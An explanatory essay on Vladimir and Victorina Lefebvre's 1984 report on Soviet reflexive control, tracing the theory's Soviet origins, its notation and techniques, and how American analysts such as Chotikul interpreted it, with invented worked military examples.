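# The Lefebvres' 1984 Report on Soviet Reflexive Control

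## How reflexive control began in the Soviet Union and reached the United States, 1963–1984

In February 1984, Vladimir and Victorina Lefebvre, a married couple who had emigrated from the Soviet Union, wrote the report *Reflexive Control: The Soviet Concept of Influencing an Adversary's Decision Making Process* for the American contractor Science Applications, Inc. It is about a theory that Vladimir began to develop as a young mathematician in Soviet military research. Reflexive control means giving an opponent grounds for freely making the decision one wants. For example, a general might light campfires in an empty valley so that the enemy commander weighs this evidence and decides to march there. Armies had used such tricks for centuries, but in the 1960s Vladimir Lefebvre tried to give them a mathematical form that a computer could handle.

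Chotikul (1986) gives a detailed account of those years in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, a study written at the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. Much of the account comes from Lefebvre himself. Chotikul bases the story of the theory's beginnings on pages 5 to 31 of the 1984 report, and interviewed Lefebvre in September 1984. The story is therefore largely one participant's version, some twenty years after the events, of work in which he is the central figure. Two of his Russian colleagues and the publication dates of publicly sold books confirm parts of it.

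### The problem at the First Computer Center

Soviet ideologists at first rejected cybernetics, the science of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience. By 1956 they had dropped their opposition. The Second World War had shown how much damage wrong decisions could do, and industry needed automation. In the early 1960s, one of the main tasks of the First Computer Center of the Ministry of Defense was to find methods for making the best possible military decision with computers. Chotikul writes that Lefebvre worked there in a sub-unit that developed algorithms under a Colonel Tkachenko.

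His colleagues used game theory for the task, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. In an invented example, an army can attack in the north or advance slowly along the whole front. The enemy has one reserve force, which can stay in the north or move south. The numbers are kilometres gained by the attacker, so the attacker wants them high and the enemy wants them low.

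| Attacker's choice | Enemy keeps reserve in the north | Enemy moves reserve south | Attacker's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Advance slowly everywhere | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The principle of the guaranteed result tells the attacker to look only at the last column and take the row with the best worst case. That is the slow advance, which yields at least 4 kilometres whatever the enemy does. The enemy can reason in the same way. Keeping the reserve in the north costs at most 4 kilometres and moving it south could cost 9, so the reserve stays. The two cautious choices meet at 4, and neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. (Many tables have no such meeting point. Game theory then has each side choose at random, with odds calculated to guarantee a certain average.)

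The principle appeals to staff officers because they can apply it without guessing what the enemy commander is thinking. But it rules out trying for the 9 in the table, since that would mean counting on the enemy to make a mistake.

### Three units and an objection

In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a different design. In place of a single calculation over a table, the computer would run a modelling system with three units:

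1. one to simulate the decisions of one's own side;
2. one to simulate the adversary's decisions;
3. one to make the decision.

The second unit is the one that departs from the guaranteed result. It has to reproduce how this particular enemy reasons from beliefs that may be false.

Lefebvre's critics answered that a sound decision must not depend on what the adversary decides, and the table shows why their objection had merit. Suppose the second unit forecasts that the reserve will go south, so the attacker strikes in the north. The attacker gains 9 kilometres if the forecast is right but only 1 if it is wrong, when caution would have secured 4.

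Lefebvre proposed reflexive control in reply. An adversary bases its decisions on information about the battlefield, both sides' troops and their ability to fight. Because the other side can reach the channels that carry this information, it can influence that information to bring about a particular decision, not just forecast one. As Chotikul describes the proposal, the adversary arrives at a false "optimal" decision that is actually optimal for the other side.

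In the example, suppose the attacker uses false radio traffic to make the enemy believe a second army is waiting in the south. If that army existed, it would gain 12 kilometres with the enemy's reserve in the north and only 2 with the reserve in the south. The enemy now calculates that it could lose 12 kilometres by keeping the reserve in the north, but at most 9 by moving it south. It applies the guaranteed-result principle correctly and moves the reserve south. The attacker then strikes in the north and gains 9 kilometres. An opponent who always plays safe is rather easy to steer, since anyone who knows the rule and can alter the table can predict the opponent's choice.

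This only partly meets the objection, because the enemy may see through the radio traffic, and then the northern attack gains only 1 kilometre. If *p* is the chance that the deception works, the attack gains 1 + 8*p* kilometres on average and the slow advance 4 + *p*, so the attack is the better choice only when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Lefebvre had replaced a guess about what the enemy would choose with a guess about whether the enemy could be fooled. The second may be the better guess to depend on, because one's own efforts can make the deception more likely to work.

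In 1964 he added a notation with letters for a side's goal, its map (its picture of the situation), its doctrine (the rule by which it turns map and goal into a decision), and the decision itself. Indices showed whose each one was. If M is the map and X and Y are the two sides, M<sub>y</sub> is the map Y actually uses, and M<sub>yx</sub> is Y's map as X imagines it. Each further letter adds a layer, so M<sub>xyx</sub> is X's idea of Y's idea of X's map. The second unit of the 1963 design applies the doctrine X attributes to Y to the map and goal X attributes to Y, to predict Y's decision. Reflexive control is written M<sub>yx</sub> → M<sub>y</sub>, meaning that the map X has drawn up for Y becomes the map Y uses. The notation gives a compact form to ideas such as "what he thinks I think he sees", which are hard to follow in ordinary language and harder to draw, and its strings of indices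 can go into an algorithm.

Chotikul writes that experiments proved the ideas effective, but she describes none that compared them with the game-theory methods. Semyonov (2017), a Russian psychologist who had attended Lefebvre's seminar, goes further in a biographical article, *Полифоническая персонология В.А. Лефевра и фундаментальное развитие рефлексивных наук о человеке*. He credits Lefebvre's work with making it possible, in simulated conflicts, to outplay an opponent who followed the game-theory strategy of Western military cybernetics. The example would lead one to expect this, but he gives no results to support the claim.

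According to Semyonov, Lefebvre was born in Leningrad in 1936, survived the German siege of the city as a child and later moved to Moscow. He took his degree at Moscow State University by correspondence in 1963, the year of the three-unit proposal, and did research on military cybernetics for the defence establishment. This supports the outline of the 1984 report's story, though Semyonov's account of these years mentions neither the First Computer Center nor Tkachenko. From the late 1950s to the mid-1960s Lefebvre also belonged to the Moscow Methodological Circle, a group around the philosopher Georgy Shchedrovitsky that studied how thinking is organised. Semyonov traces Lefebvre's work on reflection, meaning one side's representation of how the other side sees and reasons, to the combination of the circle's discussions and his military work. In his account, the idea came as much from philosophers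 as from a quarrel over game theory. It was also used in Soviet civilian planning and administration, which Rindzevičiūtė discusses under the name of reflexive management in *The future as an intellectual technology in the Soviet Union*.

### Open books and a secret report

Much of the theory appeared in ordinary Soviet bookshops. Lefebvre's first book, *Conflicting Structures*, came out in 1967, and *Algebra of Conflict*, which he wrote with Georgy Smolyan, followed in 1968. According to a footnote in Petrovsky's *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра* (2013), the second was a booklet from Znanie, a publisher of popular science. *Algebra of Conflict* defines reflexive control as the "process of transferring grounds for making decisions from one opponent to the other" and gives provocation, intrigue and disguise as examples. It also states that, unlike in a scholarly debate, "the most inventive liar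 wins in conflict".

Smolyan (2016) gave a short account of the origin in *В.А. Лефевру — 80*, a tribute for Lefebvre's eightieth birthday. He dates the work on strategic conflicts to the mid-1960s and says that it allowed a much richer description of the two sides than traditional game theory did. As Lefebvre's co-author and friend, Smolyan is hardly a disinterested witness, but he was there. He does not mention the three units or the objection that prompted the new idea, so the 1984 report, as Chotikul cites it, remains the authority on both.

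The classified part of this history is much harder to check. According to Chotikul, a KGB agent named Panov produced a classified report on Lefebvre's work. She dates the report to 1968 in her text, but the date in her chart of the theory's development appears to be 1969. She repeats a rumour that the KGB then set up its own laboratory of reflexive studies. Citing Lefebvre, she also reports that the whole subject became classified shortly after Panov's report.

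That last claim is hard to reconcile with the public record. Smolyan lists a second edition of *Conflicting Structures* in 1973. Semyonov writes that in 1971 Lefebvre defended a dissertation on reflection in engineering psychology, the first of its kind in the country, with the support of the dean of psychology at Moscow State University. By then he was running a seminar at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute, a civilian body of the Academy of Sciences, and the seminar's topics included reflexive games. An *Encyclopedia of Cybernetics* published in Kiev in 1974 had an entry under "reflexive control".

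Chotikul is not consistent about the date either. Her introduction places the top-secret classification in "the past few years", which in 1986 would mean the early 1980s. A footnote there again cites Lefebvre, who by then had lived in the United States for about a decade. Perhaps the authorities classified the military applications but not the general theory. That would fit both the openly published books and his recollection, but nothing outside his testimony establishes it.

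There is firmer evidence of senior officers' interest, because they published books. Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the Soviet General Staff and his co-author D. S. Kontorov published *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* in 1972 and *Problems of Military Systems Engineering* in 1976. K. V. Tarakanov's *Mathematics and Armed Conflict* appeared in 1974. Chotikul reports that in the 1976 book Druzhinin and Kontorov claim that reflexive control is widely used in teaching, politics, diplomacy and administration, and praise its results in training and commanding one's own troops as well as in misleading the enemy. Such claims in an officers' textbook are weak evidence that reflexive control was widely used, but they show that a general with a central post in the Soviet military thought the subject worth recommending in print.

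It is less clear how widely the term itself had spread. Chotikul describes it as well known among Soviet officers and frequent in their handbooks. But *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004), by the American analyst Timothy Thomas, reports that no Soviet military encyclopedia listed the term when Major General M. D. Ionov began writing on the subject in the 1970s, and that Ionov wrote of "control of the enemy" instead. *Reflexive control*, an article from KVBK, a Dutch association for military studies, dates the Soviet military's formal adoption to the late 1970s, almost a decade after Soviet military thinkers first took an interest. The article draws on Thomas for at least part of its account, so the two sources are not fully independent. However, a passage that Chotikul quotes from the 1976 book also uses "control of the enemy". The idea seems to have appeared in officers'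 journals before the term did.

### From Moscow to Englewood, Colorado

The theory reached the United States before Vladimir Lefebvre did. The Joint Publications Research Service, a US government translation office, published *Algebra of Conflict* in English in 1971 as JPRS 52700. *Concept, Algorithm, Decision* followed in 1975, in a series of Soviet military books translated under the auspices of the US Air Force. American analysts could therefore have read about reflexive control in English by the mid-1970s, although Chotikul found a decade later that American military publications seldom mentioned it.

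The Lefebvres left the Soviet Union with their family in 1974. Vladimir Lefebvre's subject was supposedly classified, and Soviet authorities often refused exit visas to people who had handled secrets, so his departure is a little surprising. His move to a civilian institute may have helped. In America he taught at universities and published *The Structure of Awareness* (1977) and *Algebra of Conscience* (1982), which compares Western and Soviet ethics. In *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*, Umpleby recalls meeting him at a cybernetics conference in the early 1980s, when Lefebvre was at the University of California, Irvine. Umpleby invited him to join an American team for talks with Soviet scientists, and Lefebvre warned that his participation would be a problem.

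The sources contain less about Victorina Lefebvre. Chotikul credits the 1984 report to both spouses in her bibliography but only to Vladimir in her notes. She drops Smolyan from *Algebra of Conflict* in the same way, so the omission probably means little. Semyonov lists Victorina, under her earlier surname, Dubovskaya, among the researchers in the school of reflection studies that Vladimir founded. It is not known which parts of the report she wrote.

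It is also not known who paid for the report. Chotikul's reference lists the contractor, a report number and Englewood, Colorado, but no government sponsor. The title page of her own study names its sponsor, a joint test force at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico that worked on countermeasures to enemy command and communications. Such an office would be a plausible customer for the Lefebvres' report too, but no document connects them. Semyonov writes that around the turn of the 1980s Lefebvre worked on reflexive control with civilian and military corporations in the United States. This is consistent with a contract with Science Applications, though Semyonov does not mention one. Lefebvre's own reason for writing is clearer. He told Chotikul in 1984 that the United States was vulnerable because Americans did not pay attention to how an opponent sees things, and she describes him as anxious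 to change that.

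## What the 1984 report told American analysts

The full text of the Lefebvres' report does not appear to be available online, and outsiders know its contents mainly from two later works. Chotikul's 1986 study cites the report by page in four footnotes and summarises more of it without page numbers. The other work is *Russian reflexive control is subverting the American political landscape*, an opinionated article that the American military news site SOFREP ran while Donald Trump was president-elect. It quotes several passages from the report and includes an interview with Vladimir Lefebvre.

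| Page of the 1984 report | Subject | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Definition of reflexive control | Chotikul |
| 5–31 | The theory's Soviet history | Chotikul |
| 125–126 | Propaganda suggesting that the two societies are alike | Chotikul |
| 135 | Which Soviet bodies plan propaganda | SOFREP |
| 144–145 | Constructive and destructive reflexive control | Chotikul |

The report therefore ran to at least 145 pages. Its number seems to be SAI-84-024-FSRC-E, although the scan of Chotikul's footnote is hard to read there. Neither work gives a page citation for anything between pages 32 and 124, where much of the technical material would probably be.

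Chotikul and SOFREP both make mistakes. Chotikul calls Panov, who wrote the classified Soviet report on Lefebvre's work, a KGB agent. SOFREP, which spoke to Lefebvre, describes Panov as a professor who founded a scientific institute and brought the idea to the KGB's attention. SOFREP attributes one quotation to page 142 of Chotikul's study, but 142 is her footnote number and the quotation comes from *Algebra of Conflict*. Its reference to page 135 of the 1984 report is more credible, because that page is close to the propaganda passage Chotikul cites. SOFREP doesn't mention Victorina Lefebvre.

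### A definition that includes true information

On page 4 the Lefebvres define reflexive control as giving a partner or an opponent "specially prepared information" so that he will choose, voluntarily, the decision that the sender has fixed in advance. This information can be true. Just before the definition, in a sentence SOFREP quotes, they write that to fix in advance what an adversary or an ally will decide, "sometimes it is necessary to send him true information".

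The 1960s definition was narrower, at least in tone. In *Algebra of Conflict*, Lefebvre and Smolyan had written of grounds passing from one opponent to the other, and all their examples were kinds of deceit. By 1984 the other side could be a partner and the information could be true. Some of the difference may come from translation. Klarić and Mandić's *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control* reproduces what is evidently the same early passage with "party" where the American translation has "opponent". Many later Western writers have repeated the 1984 wording.

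Lefebvre explained the wider definition when SOFREP interviewed him more than thirty years later. The classified Soviet works on tactics and strategy that he read in the 1960s dealt only with disinformation, and he thought this was too narrow because what mattered was controlling the enemy's decision. His example was a true leak about a coming rocket attack, which benefits the other side by leading it to evacuate its civilians.

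The definition's breadth makes it hard to apply. A warning, an advertisement and a forged order can all meet it if the sender chose the information to produce a particular decision. The sender's plan distinguishes reflexive control, but an outside analyst usually sees only the information and the decision that followed. Without a captured planning document, it is hard to tell reflexive control from ordinary persuasion or luck.

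### How information becomes a decision

Behind the definition lies the scheme of map, goal, doctrine and decision that Lefebvre had put into letters in 1964. With M, G, D and P for those four, an opponent Y reaches its decision like this, in ordinary function notation:

P<sub>y</sub> = D<sub>y</sub>(M<sub>y</sub>, G<sub>y</sub>)

The other side, X, cannot give Y orders, but it can influence what Y sees and hears, and through that the map and to some extent the goal and the doctrine. To use reflexive control through the map, X would have to do four things:

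1. build a model of Y, with the map, goal and doctrine that X believes Y has;
2. choose the decision it wants Y to make;
3. work backwards to a map that would lead the modelled Y to that decision;
4. arrange the evidence so that the real Y comes to hold that map.

Y then reasons for itself, and in that sense decides "voluntarily". In a passage of *Algebra of Conflict* that Chotikul quotes, the opponent "is able to logically derive his own decision", although the other side has already determined what it will be. She adds that the method does not depend on how well Y reasons. X only has to imitate Y's reasoning accurately, including its mistakes.

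The plan can fail because Y sees through the evidence. It can also fail when Y believes every planted sign but does something unexpected because X misunderstood Y's doctrine. Suppose X makes its army look overwhelming so that Y will retreat. If Y's commander has orders to hold the position at any cost, a convincing display could instead make Y dig in and call for reinforcements, leaving X worse off than before.

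### Ten techniques

Chotikul says the report describes ten techniques in detail. She lists their names and symbols with very little explanation, so the military examples in this list are invented.

1. Transferring false information about the situation. X parks dummy tanks in a wood.
2. Creating a goal for the opponent. X threatens a town that Y had not planned to defend, and Y makes holding it one of its aims.
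3. Creating a doctrine for the opponent. X shells a sector before each of several attacks, until Y treats shelling as a reliable warning. Then X attacks somewhere else without shelling.
4. Transferring a decision. X sends one of Y's units a forged order.
5. Transferring an image of the "stage", apparently the situation as one side pictures it. X lets Y capture a staff map, from which Y learns what X supposedly believes.
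6. A transformation that works on a deeper picture of the situation.
7. A similar transformation, apparently of a goal.
8. A similar transformation, apparently of a doctrine.
9. A chain that links several such steps and ends in a decision.
10. Neutralising the opponent's deductions. X varies its habits so much that Y can infer nothing from them.

Scanning has garbled many of the symbols in copies of Chotikul's study, but the pattern of the simpler ones is clear. The first technique is M<sub>yx</sub> → M<sub>y</sub>, which is also the general formula for reflexive control. The second, G<sub>yx</sub> → G<sub>y</sub>, is the same operation on a goal. The fourth, P<sub>yx</sub> → P<sub>y</sub>, gives Y the result without the reasoning. It fits the definition less well than the others because a unit that obeys a forged order has not derived anything from grounds.

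The symbols for the three transformations are too damaged to reconstruct reliably, but they seem to begin with three indices, as in M<sub>yxy</sub>, which is Y's idea of X's idea of Y's map. Suppose Y has set out dummy guns. X knows they are fake but moves its troops as if it feared them, so Y concludes that X thinks the guns are real, and Y leaves that sector almost empty. X has influenced what Y thinks X thinks. It is uncertain whether the Lefebvres meant exactly this kind of manoeuvre. Chotikul notes only that the more complicated chains become usable as a side gets better at reflection.

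She also thinks that in combat, the opponent's goals and view of the situation are the easiest parts of its decision process to influence. A show of force might do this, for example, or a threat that provokes the wrong countermeasure. Doctrine is plausibly harder to change, because officers acquire it over years of training and a few days of misleading shelling may not shift it. She offers no cases to support the ranking.

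Colonel-General Druzhinin and Kontorov, whose Soviet textbook recommended reflexive control, listed only four methods: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (showing that one is ready to act) and stimulation (giving the enemy information that prompts a particular action). They sorted the methods mostly by what one's own side does, whereas most of the Lefebvres' ten techniques name what has to change in the opponent's reasoning. Camouflage could serve the first technique, the fifth or the tenth. The longer list would have given an American intelligence officer useful questions to ask about a suspicious event, but no way to determine which answer was right.

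Reflexive control does not require a special channel for passing information to the adversary. In a passage that SOFREP quotes without a page number, presumably from the report, Lefebvre calls another author's military analysis "quite traditional" except that its author deliberately sets out to influence the adversary's decision. That author proposes conveying the information through "a real maneuver of troops on the battlefield" rather than forged documents or staged radio traffic. Real troops are more convincing than a forged document, but they cannot fight elsewhere during the maneuver.

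### Steering a decision and wrecking one

Pages 144 and 145 divide reflexive control into two types. As Chotikul summarises them, constructive reflexive control leads the enemy to voluntarily make a decision that favours the controlling side. Destructive reflexive control destroys, paralyses or neutralises the enemy's decision-making procedures.

Destructive control does not fit easily with the definition on page 4, which requires a predetermined decision. If X floods Y's headquarters with contradictory reports, Y may hesitate, split its forces or attack at random, and X cannot say in advance which. The definition could still hold if "no decision in time" counts as the decision X wanted, but only when delay is all X needs, for instance while it crosses a river. Otherwise, destructive control leaves X with an unpredictable enemy, though it requires less knowledge than constructive control,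 which makes Y predictable but depends on a good model of how Y reasons. The tenth technique, neutralising the opponent's deductions, looks more like the destructive type, but Chotikul does not sort the ten techniques by type.

In the same passage she distinguishes two ways to exercise control. X can change how its enemy, Y, processes information, or it can select the messages Y receives. Dummy tanks are an example of the second. The repeated shelling in the third technique is closer to the first, since it changes how Y will interpret later signs.

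### Propaganda that stresses similarity

The report also discussed propaganda aimed at civilians. In the passage from pages 125 and 126 that Chotikul quotes, Lefebvre writes that such propaganda succeeds mainly by "masking the very fact of influence". One way to do this is to suggest that Soviet and American societies are symmetrical, with remarks such as "You have red tape and we have red tape" and "You want peace, and we want peace". He writes that the propagandists intend for Western audiences who accept the similarity to stop doubting the sincerity of Soviet representatives.

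In the scheme, such a remark influences Americans some time before they face any particular decision. It gives them a rule for interpreting later Soviet statements, which is to read them as they would read American ones. This resembles creating a doctrine more than planting a false fact.

Both countries did have red tape, but the definition allows for true information, so a remark can be true and still be manipulative. A friendly manner does not rule out manipulation either, since hiding the influence is part of the method. A reader who applied the passage without restraint could treat every conciliatory Soviet remark as an operation. To separate operations from sincere remarks, an analyst would need evidence of planning, such as instructions to speakers or the same phrases appearing at the same time in unconnected sources.

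The passage SOFREP quotes from page 135 describes who did this planning. The Communist Party's Central Committee apparently produced the main ideas and prioritised the goals. The KGB turned them into a strategy for influencing the outside world, and Service A of its First Main Department apparently coordinated the projects. Its Fifth Department handled operations to "neutralize" people or organisations that seemed harmful. Before Soviet citizens travelled abroad, special instructors told them which topics to raise and which to avoid.

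That is specific enough for an analyst to check against other intelligence, so it is more useful than a general warning about Soviet cunning. But Lefebvre was not an insider. He told SOFREP that he gave a seminar to KGB scientists and then refused an invitation to work on the theory for the KGB, and he had left the Soviet Union ten years before the report. He uses "apparently" twice in the passage, which suggests that he was partly inferring the arrangement.

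### Whether the deeper thinker wins

A side's rank of reflection is the number of levels of "what the opponent thinks" that it takes into account. A side that looks only at the situation has rank zero. At rank one, it also considers how the opponent sees the situation, and at rank two, how the opponent thinks this side sees it. According to Chotikul, the Soviets believed that the side with the higher rank has the advantage in a conflict.

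She does not attribute this claim to the 1984 report. The only footnote to the passage cites her interview with Lefebvre, in which he also gave the Soviet Union a higher rank than the United States. The Lefebvres very probably discussed rank in the report, since several of the ten techniques make little sense without it, but it is unknown whether they claimed that the higher rank had a general advantage.

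In an invented example, X has 6 brigades in the north and 2 in the south, and plans to attack in the north. It uses camouflage and dummies to show 2 in the north and 6 in the south. Y divides its own 8 brigades in proportion to what it sees, sending 2 north and 6 south. X's 6 northern brigades then attack Y's 2. Y has rank zero because it believed the display, and X has rank one because it planned around what Y would see.

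If Y reaches rank two, it considers what X wants it to believe, suspects that the display is reversed, and puts 6 brigades in the north. X's 6 brigades there then face an equal force, and the trick fails. If X, at rank three, can foresee this suspicion, it should remove the camouflage and show its real positions. Y assumes these are reversed too and sends only 2 brigades north, so X regains its three-to-one advantage without having shown anything false.

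The higher rank has won every time so far, but it can fail if X misjudges Y. Suppose X prepares for a suspicious opponent and meets a trusting one. X shows its real positions, Y believes them, and 6 brigades meet 6. X gains nothing from being three ranks ahead, though the simple trick of rank one would have worked. The table shows how many of Y's brigades face X's 6 in the north.

| X's display | Y believes it | Y assumes it is reversed |
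|---|---|---|
| False: 2 north, 6 south | 2 | 6 |
| True: 6 north, 2 south | 6 | 2 |

X needs to judge correctly how far ahead Y is thinking, then think exactly one level further. Chotikul warns against underestimating the enemy's rank, but in this example overestimating it is just as bad for X.

Y can also avoid guessing by ignoring the display and putting 4 brigades on each side. X's 6 then meet 4 whatever X displays, so X gains nothing from understanding how Y thinks. Lefebvre had argued against this guaranteed-result reasoning in the 1960s. In the earlier radio example, caution made the enemy easy to steer because the enemy still believed the false traffic, but here it protects Y because Y ignores the suspect information. This is sensible only if Y has good reason to distrust the display, since an honest one would have let Y match X exactly.

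### Control without feedback

In control theory, feedback is information about the effects of one's actions that allows one to correct them. A thermostat uses feedback when it measures the temperature of a room and switches off the heating. Chotikul writes that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control could work without feedback, which had seemed necessary for every kind of control. In her account, feedback helps to measure results and correct mistakes, but one can omit it "without adverse results" where it is too difficult or expensive. SOFREP credits the finding to Lefebvre and makes the stronger claim that a single input of disinformation is enough.

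Neither gives a page of the 1984 report for this claim or describes the experiments. The brigade example supports a weaker version of the claim. X can set out its false display in the evening and attack at dawn without learning where Y's brigades went. If Y trusts the display and divides its forces as X expects, the attack meets 2 brigades.

If X is unsure of Y, however, the missing report matters. Let *q* be the chance that Y assumes the display is reversed. X's 6 brigades then meet an average of 2(1 − *q*) + 6*q* = 2 + 4*q* brigades. If *q* is one quarter, the average is 3, but X meets 2 brigades in about three attacks out of four and 6 in the other. A scout who counted Y's northern brigades before dawn would let X call off the attack when there were 6. X can do without feedback only if it already knows how Y will respond, and it would most likely have learned that by watching Y's past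 responses.

The passage on page 135 also counts against the stronger version. In it, Lefebvre assigns "operative feedback and control of effectiveness" in Soviet propaganda to the Second Service of the KGB's Second Main Department, whose duties included watching Soviet citizens abroad. If SOFREP quotes the passage correctly, American readers learned from the report that a KGB department collected the feedback that reflexive control supposedly did not need.

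## How American military researchers used the report in the 1980s

Chotikul used the 1984 report in her study, which she finished in July 1986 for the joint test force at Kirtland Air Force Base. She was then a research technician in operations research at the Naval Postgraduate School. She calls Lefebvre's works authoritative and refers serious students to them for the mathematics, which she neither checks nor extends. She asked instead why such a theory had developed in the Soviet Union and how much it should worry Americans.

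She worked from published Soviet and Western literature and from interviews with two émigrés, whom her preface does not name. Lefebvre was evidently one of them. The other may have been Vladimir Ozernoy, who lectured at the school on Soviet operations research a week after her interview with Lefebvre, though her notes cite only the lecture. She describes the work as exploratory, not scientific, and sets out four hypotheses:

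1. Soviet leaders had practised reflexive control throughout Soviet history, before anyone made it a formal theory.
2. Reflexive control was an integral part of Soviet decision-making and reflected a wish to make events predictable.
3. Cybernetics played an important part in turning the practice into a theory.
4. The theory was more advanced than Americans realised and deserved more attention as a matter of national security.

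Chotikul also adapted a diagram from pages 35 to 37 of the 1984 report, a little further into its technical part than the passages she cites in footnotes. The diagram extends the scheme of nested pictures from two parties to three.

Much of her other evidence comes from writers on Russian history and character. She describes a theory that Russian peasants enraged their infants by swaddling them tightly, and that the infants attributed this rage to other people and grew up suspicious. She admits that the theory has limited scientific acceptance. She also cites the Soviet record in chess and a remark by Lefebvre, who told a student seminar at the school that guessing games based on reflexive control were as common among Soviet schoolchildren as jump rope was among American ones. But American children also play a guessing game of this kind, rock paper scissors, and a country can produce chess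 champions by paying for chess schools.

The claim about Soviet history is also hard to disprove, because Chotikul uses the term "reflexive control" so broadly. She applies it to the Soviet state's influence on its own citizens, such as teaching them that communism was inevitable. If schooling and propaganda count, most states have practised reflexive control for as long as they have existed. She anticipates a version of this objection, using American advertising and mass media as the example, and answers that the Soviet Union sought total control, not just influence. That difference in aim and scale does not show that the Soviet technique was special.

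### Measuring a society's rank

On 12 September 1984 Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole had a rank of reflection of zero. He put Soviet society at rank one and said that deliberate education was raising it rapidly. She reports no test behind these numbers.

A whole society seems unlikely to have a single rank, since the same American might be at rank zero when reading a speech in *Pravda* and at rank two when playing poker. The American government was not entirely at rank zero either. According to Umpleby, President Kennedy was so surprised by Nikita Khrushchev at their 1961 meeting in Vienna that he had the CIA create an office to write psychological profiles of foreign leaders and brief American diplomats.

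Chotikul points out that the Soviet Union had an institute with thousands of specialists on the United States and Canada, and that America had no equivalent. The comparison is relevant as a measure of effort, but the Soviet specialists could all have misunderstood America in the same way.

A guessing game that economists use would come closer to measuring rank. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is nearest to two-thirds of the average wins. Players who don't think about the others might pick anything, so their average is about 50. A player who expects this picks 33, and a player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. Researchers could have compared the picks of American officers with those of recent Soviet émigrés. But someone who picks 33 may be able to think further and doubt that the other players will, so the game measures people's opinion of their opponents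 as well as their own depth of thought.

### Two systems of ethics

Lefebvre had questioned émigrés, but about ethics. His book *Algebra of Conscience* contrasts two ethical systems. People in the Western system disapprove of using evil means for a good end but approve of compromise with an opponent, while people in the Soviet system accept such means and despise such compromise. Lefebvre traced the difference to the form of each society's moral rules. The Ten Commandments forbid evil acts, whereas the Soviet "Moral Code of a Builder of Communism" calls for honesty and modesty but does not forbid evil, so a believer in the code may use evil if good requires it.

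Chotikul combined this theory with the 1984 report's warning about propaganda that stresses similarity. She argues that an American who reads a high-minded Soviet declaration assumes its writers would also refuse to lie for a good cause. In her account, the American makes the false assumption unprompted, and the Soviets only have to leave it uncorrected.

The evidence for two systems includes a survey of 62 Americans and 84 recent Soviet immigrants, described in UC Irvine's *The United States and Soviet Union Are Separated by Something More* (1982), a press release for the book. According to the release, 8 percent of the Americans and 62 percent of the immigrants agreed that one may send a close friend a cheat sheet during a competitive exam. Tables attached to the release cover other statements, and Chotikul prints what looks like a later version of one table. Both survive in poor scans.

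| Statement | Americans who agreed | Soviet émigrés, UC Irvine | Soviet émigrés, Chotikul |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court can exceed the legal punishment to deter others | 11.1% | 76.1% | 80.6% |
| A doctor should hide a cancer diagnosis to reduce suffering | under 5% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| A good person would not seek compromise with an insolent one | 24.1% | 73.6% | 70.0% |
| A rescuer was right not to negotiate with hijackers | about 25% | 55.4% | 58.5% |

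The margins of error show that these figures come from more than one group of people. For a share *p* with a 95 percent margin of *w*, the number of respondents is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)(1.96/*w*)². In UC Irvine's survey, 37.5 percent of the immigrants agreed with the negative version of the cheat-sheet statement, with a margin of 10.3 points, which gives about 85 people, close to the stated 84. For the statements in the table, the formula gives nearly 90 Americans and about 110 émigrés in UC Irvine's version, and about 140 émigrés in Chotikul's. Chotikul credits her figures partly to the book and partly to a class handout, so Lefebvre had probably continued to collect answers.

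Most of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but it is less clear what they measure. The émigrés had chosen to leave the Soviet Union, so they may have differed from the people who stayed, especially the officers and officials who would practise reflexive control. Answers to the cancer question may reflect medical custom more than a general view of good and evil. UC Irvine's figure for the hijacking question has a margin of error of 9.3 points, so it does not establish that most such émigrés opposed negotiation.

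Chotikul's contrast between two peoples may also have been a poor guide to how their armed forces differed. An anecdote from Umpleby, for which he gives no counts, suggests that profession can matter more than nationality. He tells audiences about a fire-breathing dragon that approaches two paper castles. The hero of one castle greets it with open arms, the hero of the other goes out with sword and shield, and both burn. Umpleby then asks people which castle they would rather live in. The closer he is to Moscow, the more of them choose the armed hero's castle. The exception is the Pentagon, where almost everyone chose it.

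### Secrecy as a sign of importance

Chotikul concedes that nobody can scientifically validate her hypotheses about Soviet history and decision-making. She finds the role of cybernetics easier to support, because Soviet authors wrote about it openly. She supports the claim that reflexive control was more advanced than Americans realised by citing General Druzhinin's interest in it and reports that the research was classified.

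Secrecy is some evidence of importance, since officials have less reason to hide a subject they think worthless. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the Soviet state hid unimportant things. Suppose, for illustration, that it classified 90 percent of its important military research and 60 percent of the rest. An analyst who starts with even odds that reflexive control is important, and learns it is secret, should raise the probability only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60 percent. The probability should be lower still if the only witness to the secrecy is the theory's inventor. Secrecy is also evidence only that officials valued the method, and they can value one that does not work.

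Chotikul treats both secrecy about reflexive control and the publication of Druzhinin's textbook as signs of the theory's importance. If she counts both, neither can help her tell an important theory from an unimportant one.

### When the opponent seems friendly

Near the end of her study, Chotikul concedes that the sceptics may be right and that there may be no threat. Mikhail Gorbachev was by then the Soviet leader, and Margaret Thatcher thought the West could negotiate with him. But Chotikul warns that an appearance of "non-threat and non-influence" is probably the main element of reflexive control, so it should not make Americans complacent.

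As with the remarks about red tape, friendliness is consistent with manipulation but is not evidence of it. She does not quite say that it is, but her warning keeps Soviet friendliness from counting against the thesis, since it might be hiding the threat that hostility would confirm.

One way to test for deception is to look for acts that would set a deceiver back too far, such as giving up weapons under inspection. Gorbachev agreed to this in December 1987, when he signed a treaty to destroy a whole class of missiles. Yet even that could fit Chotikul's argument. She had already explained Soviet support for détente in the 1970s as a tactical retreat of the kind Lenin recommended, meant to gain time until conditions improved. To make her thesis testable, she needed to name in advance a Soviet act that would count against it, but she named none.

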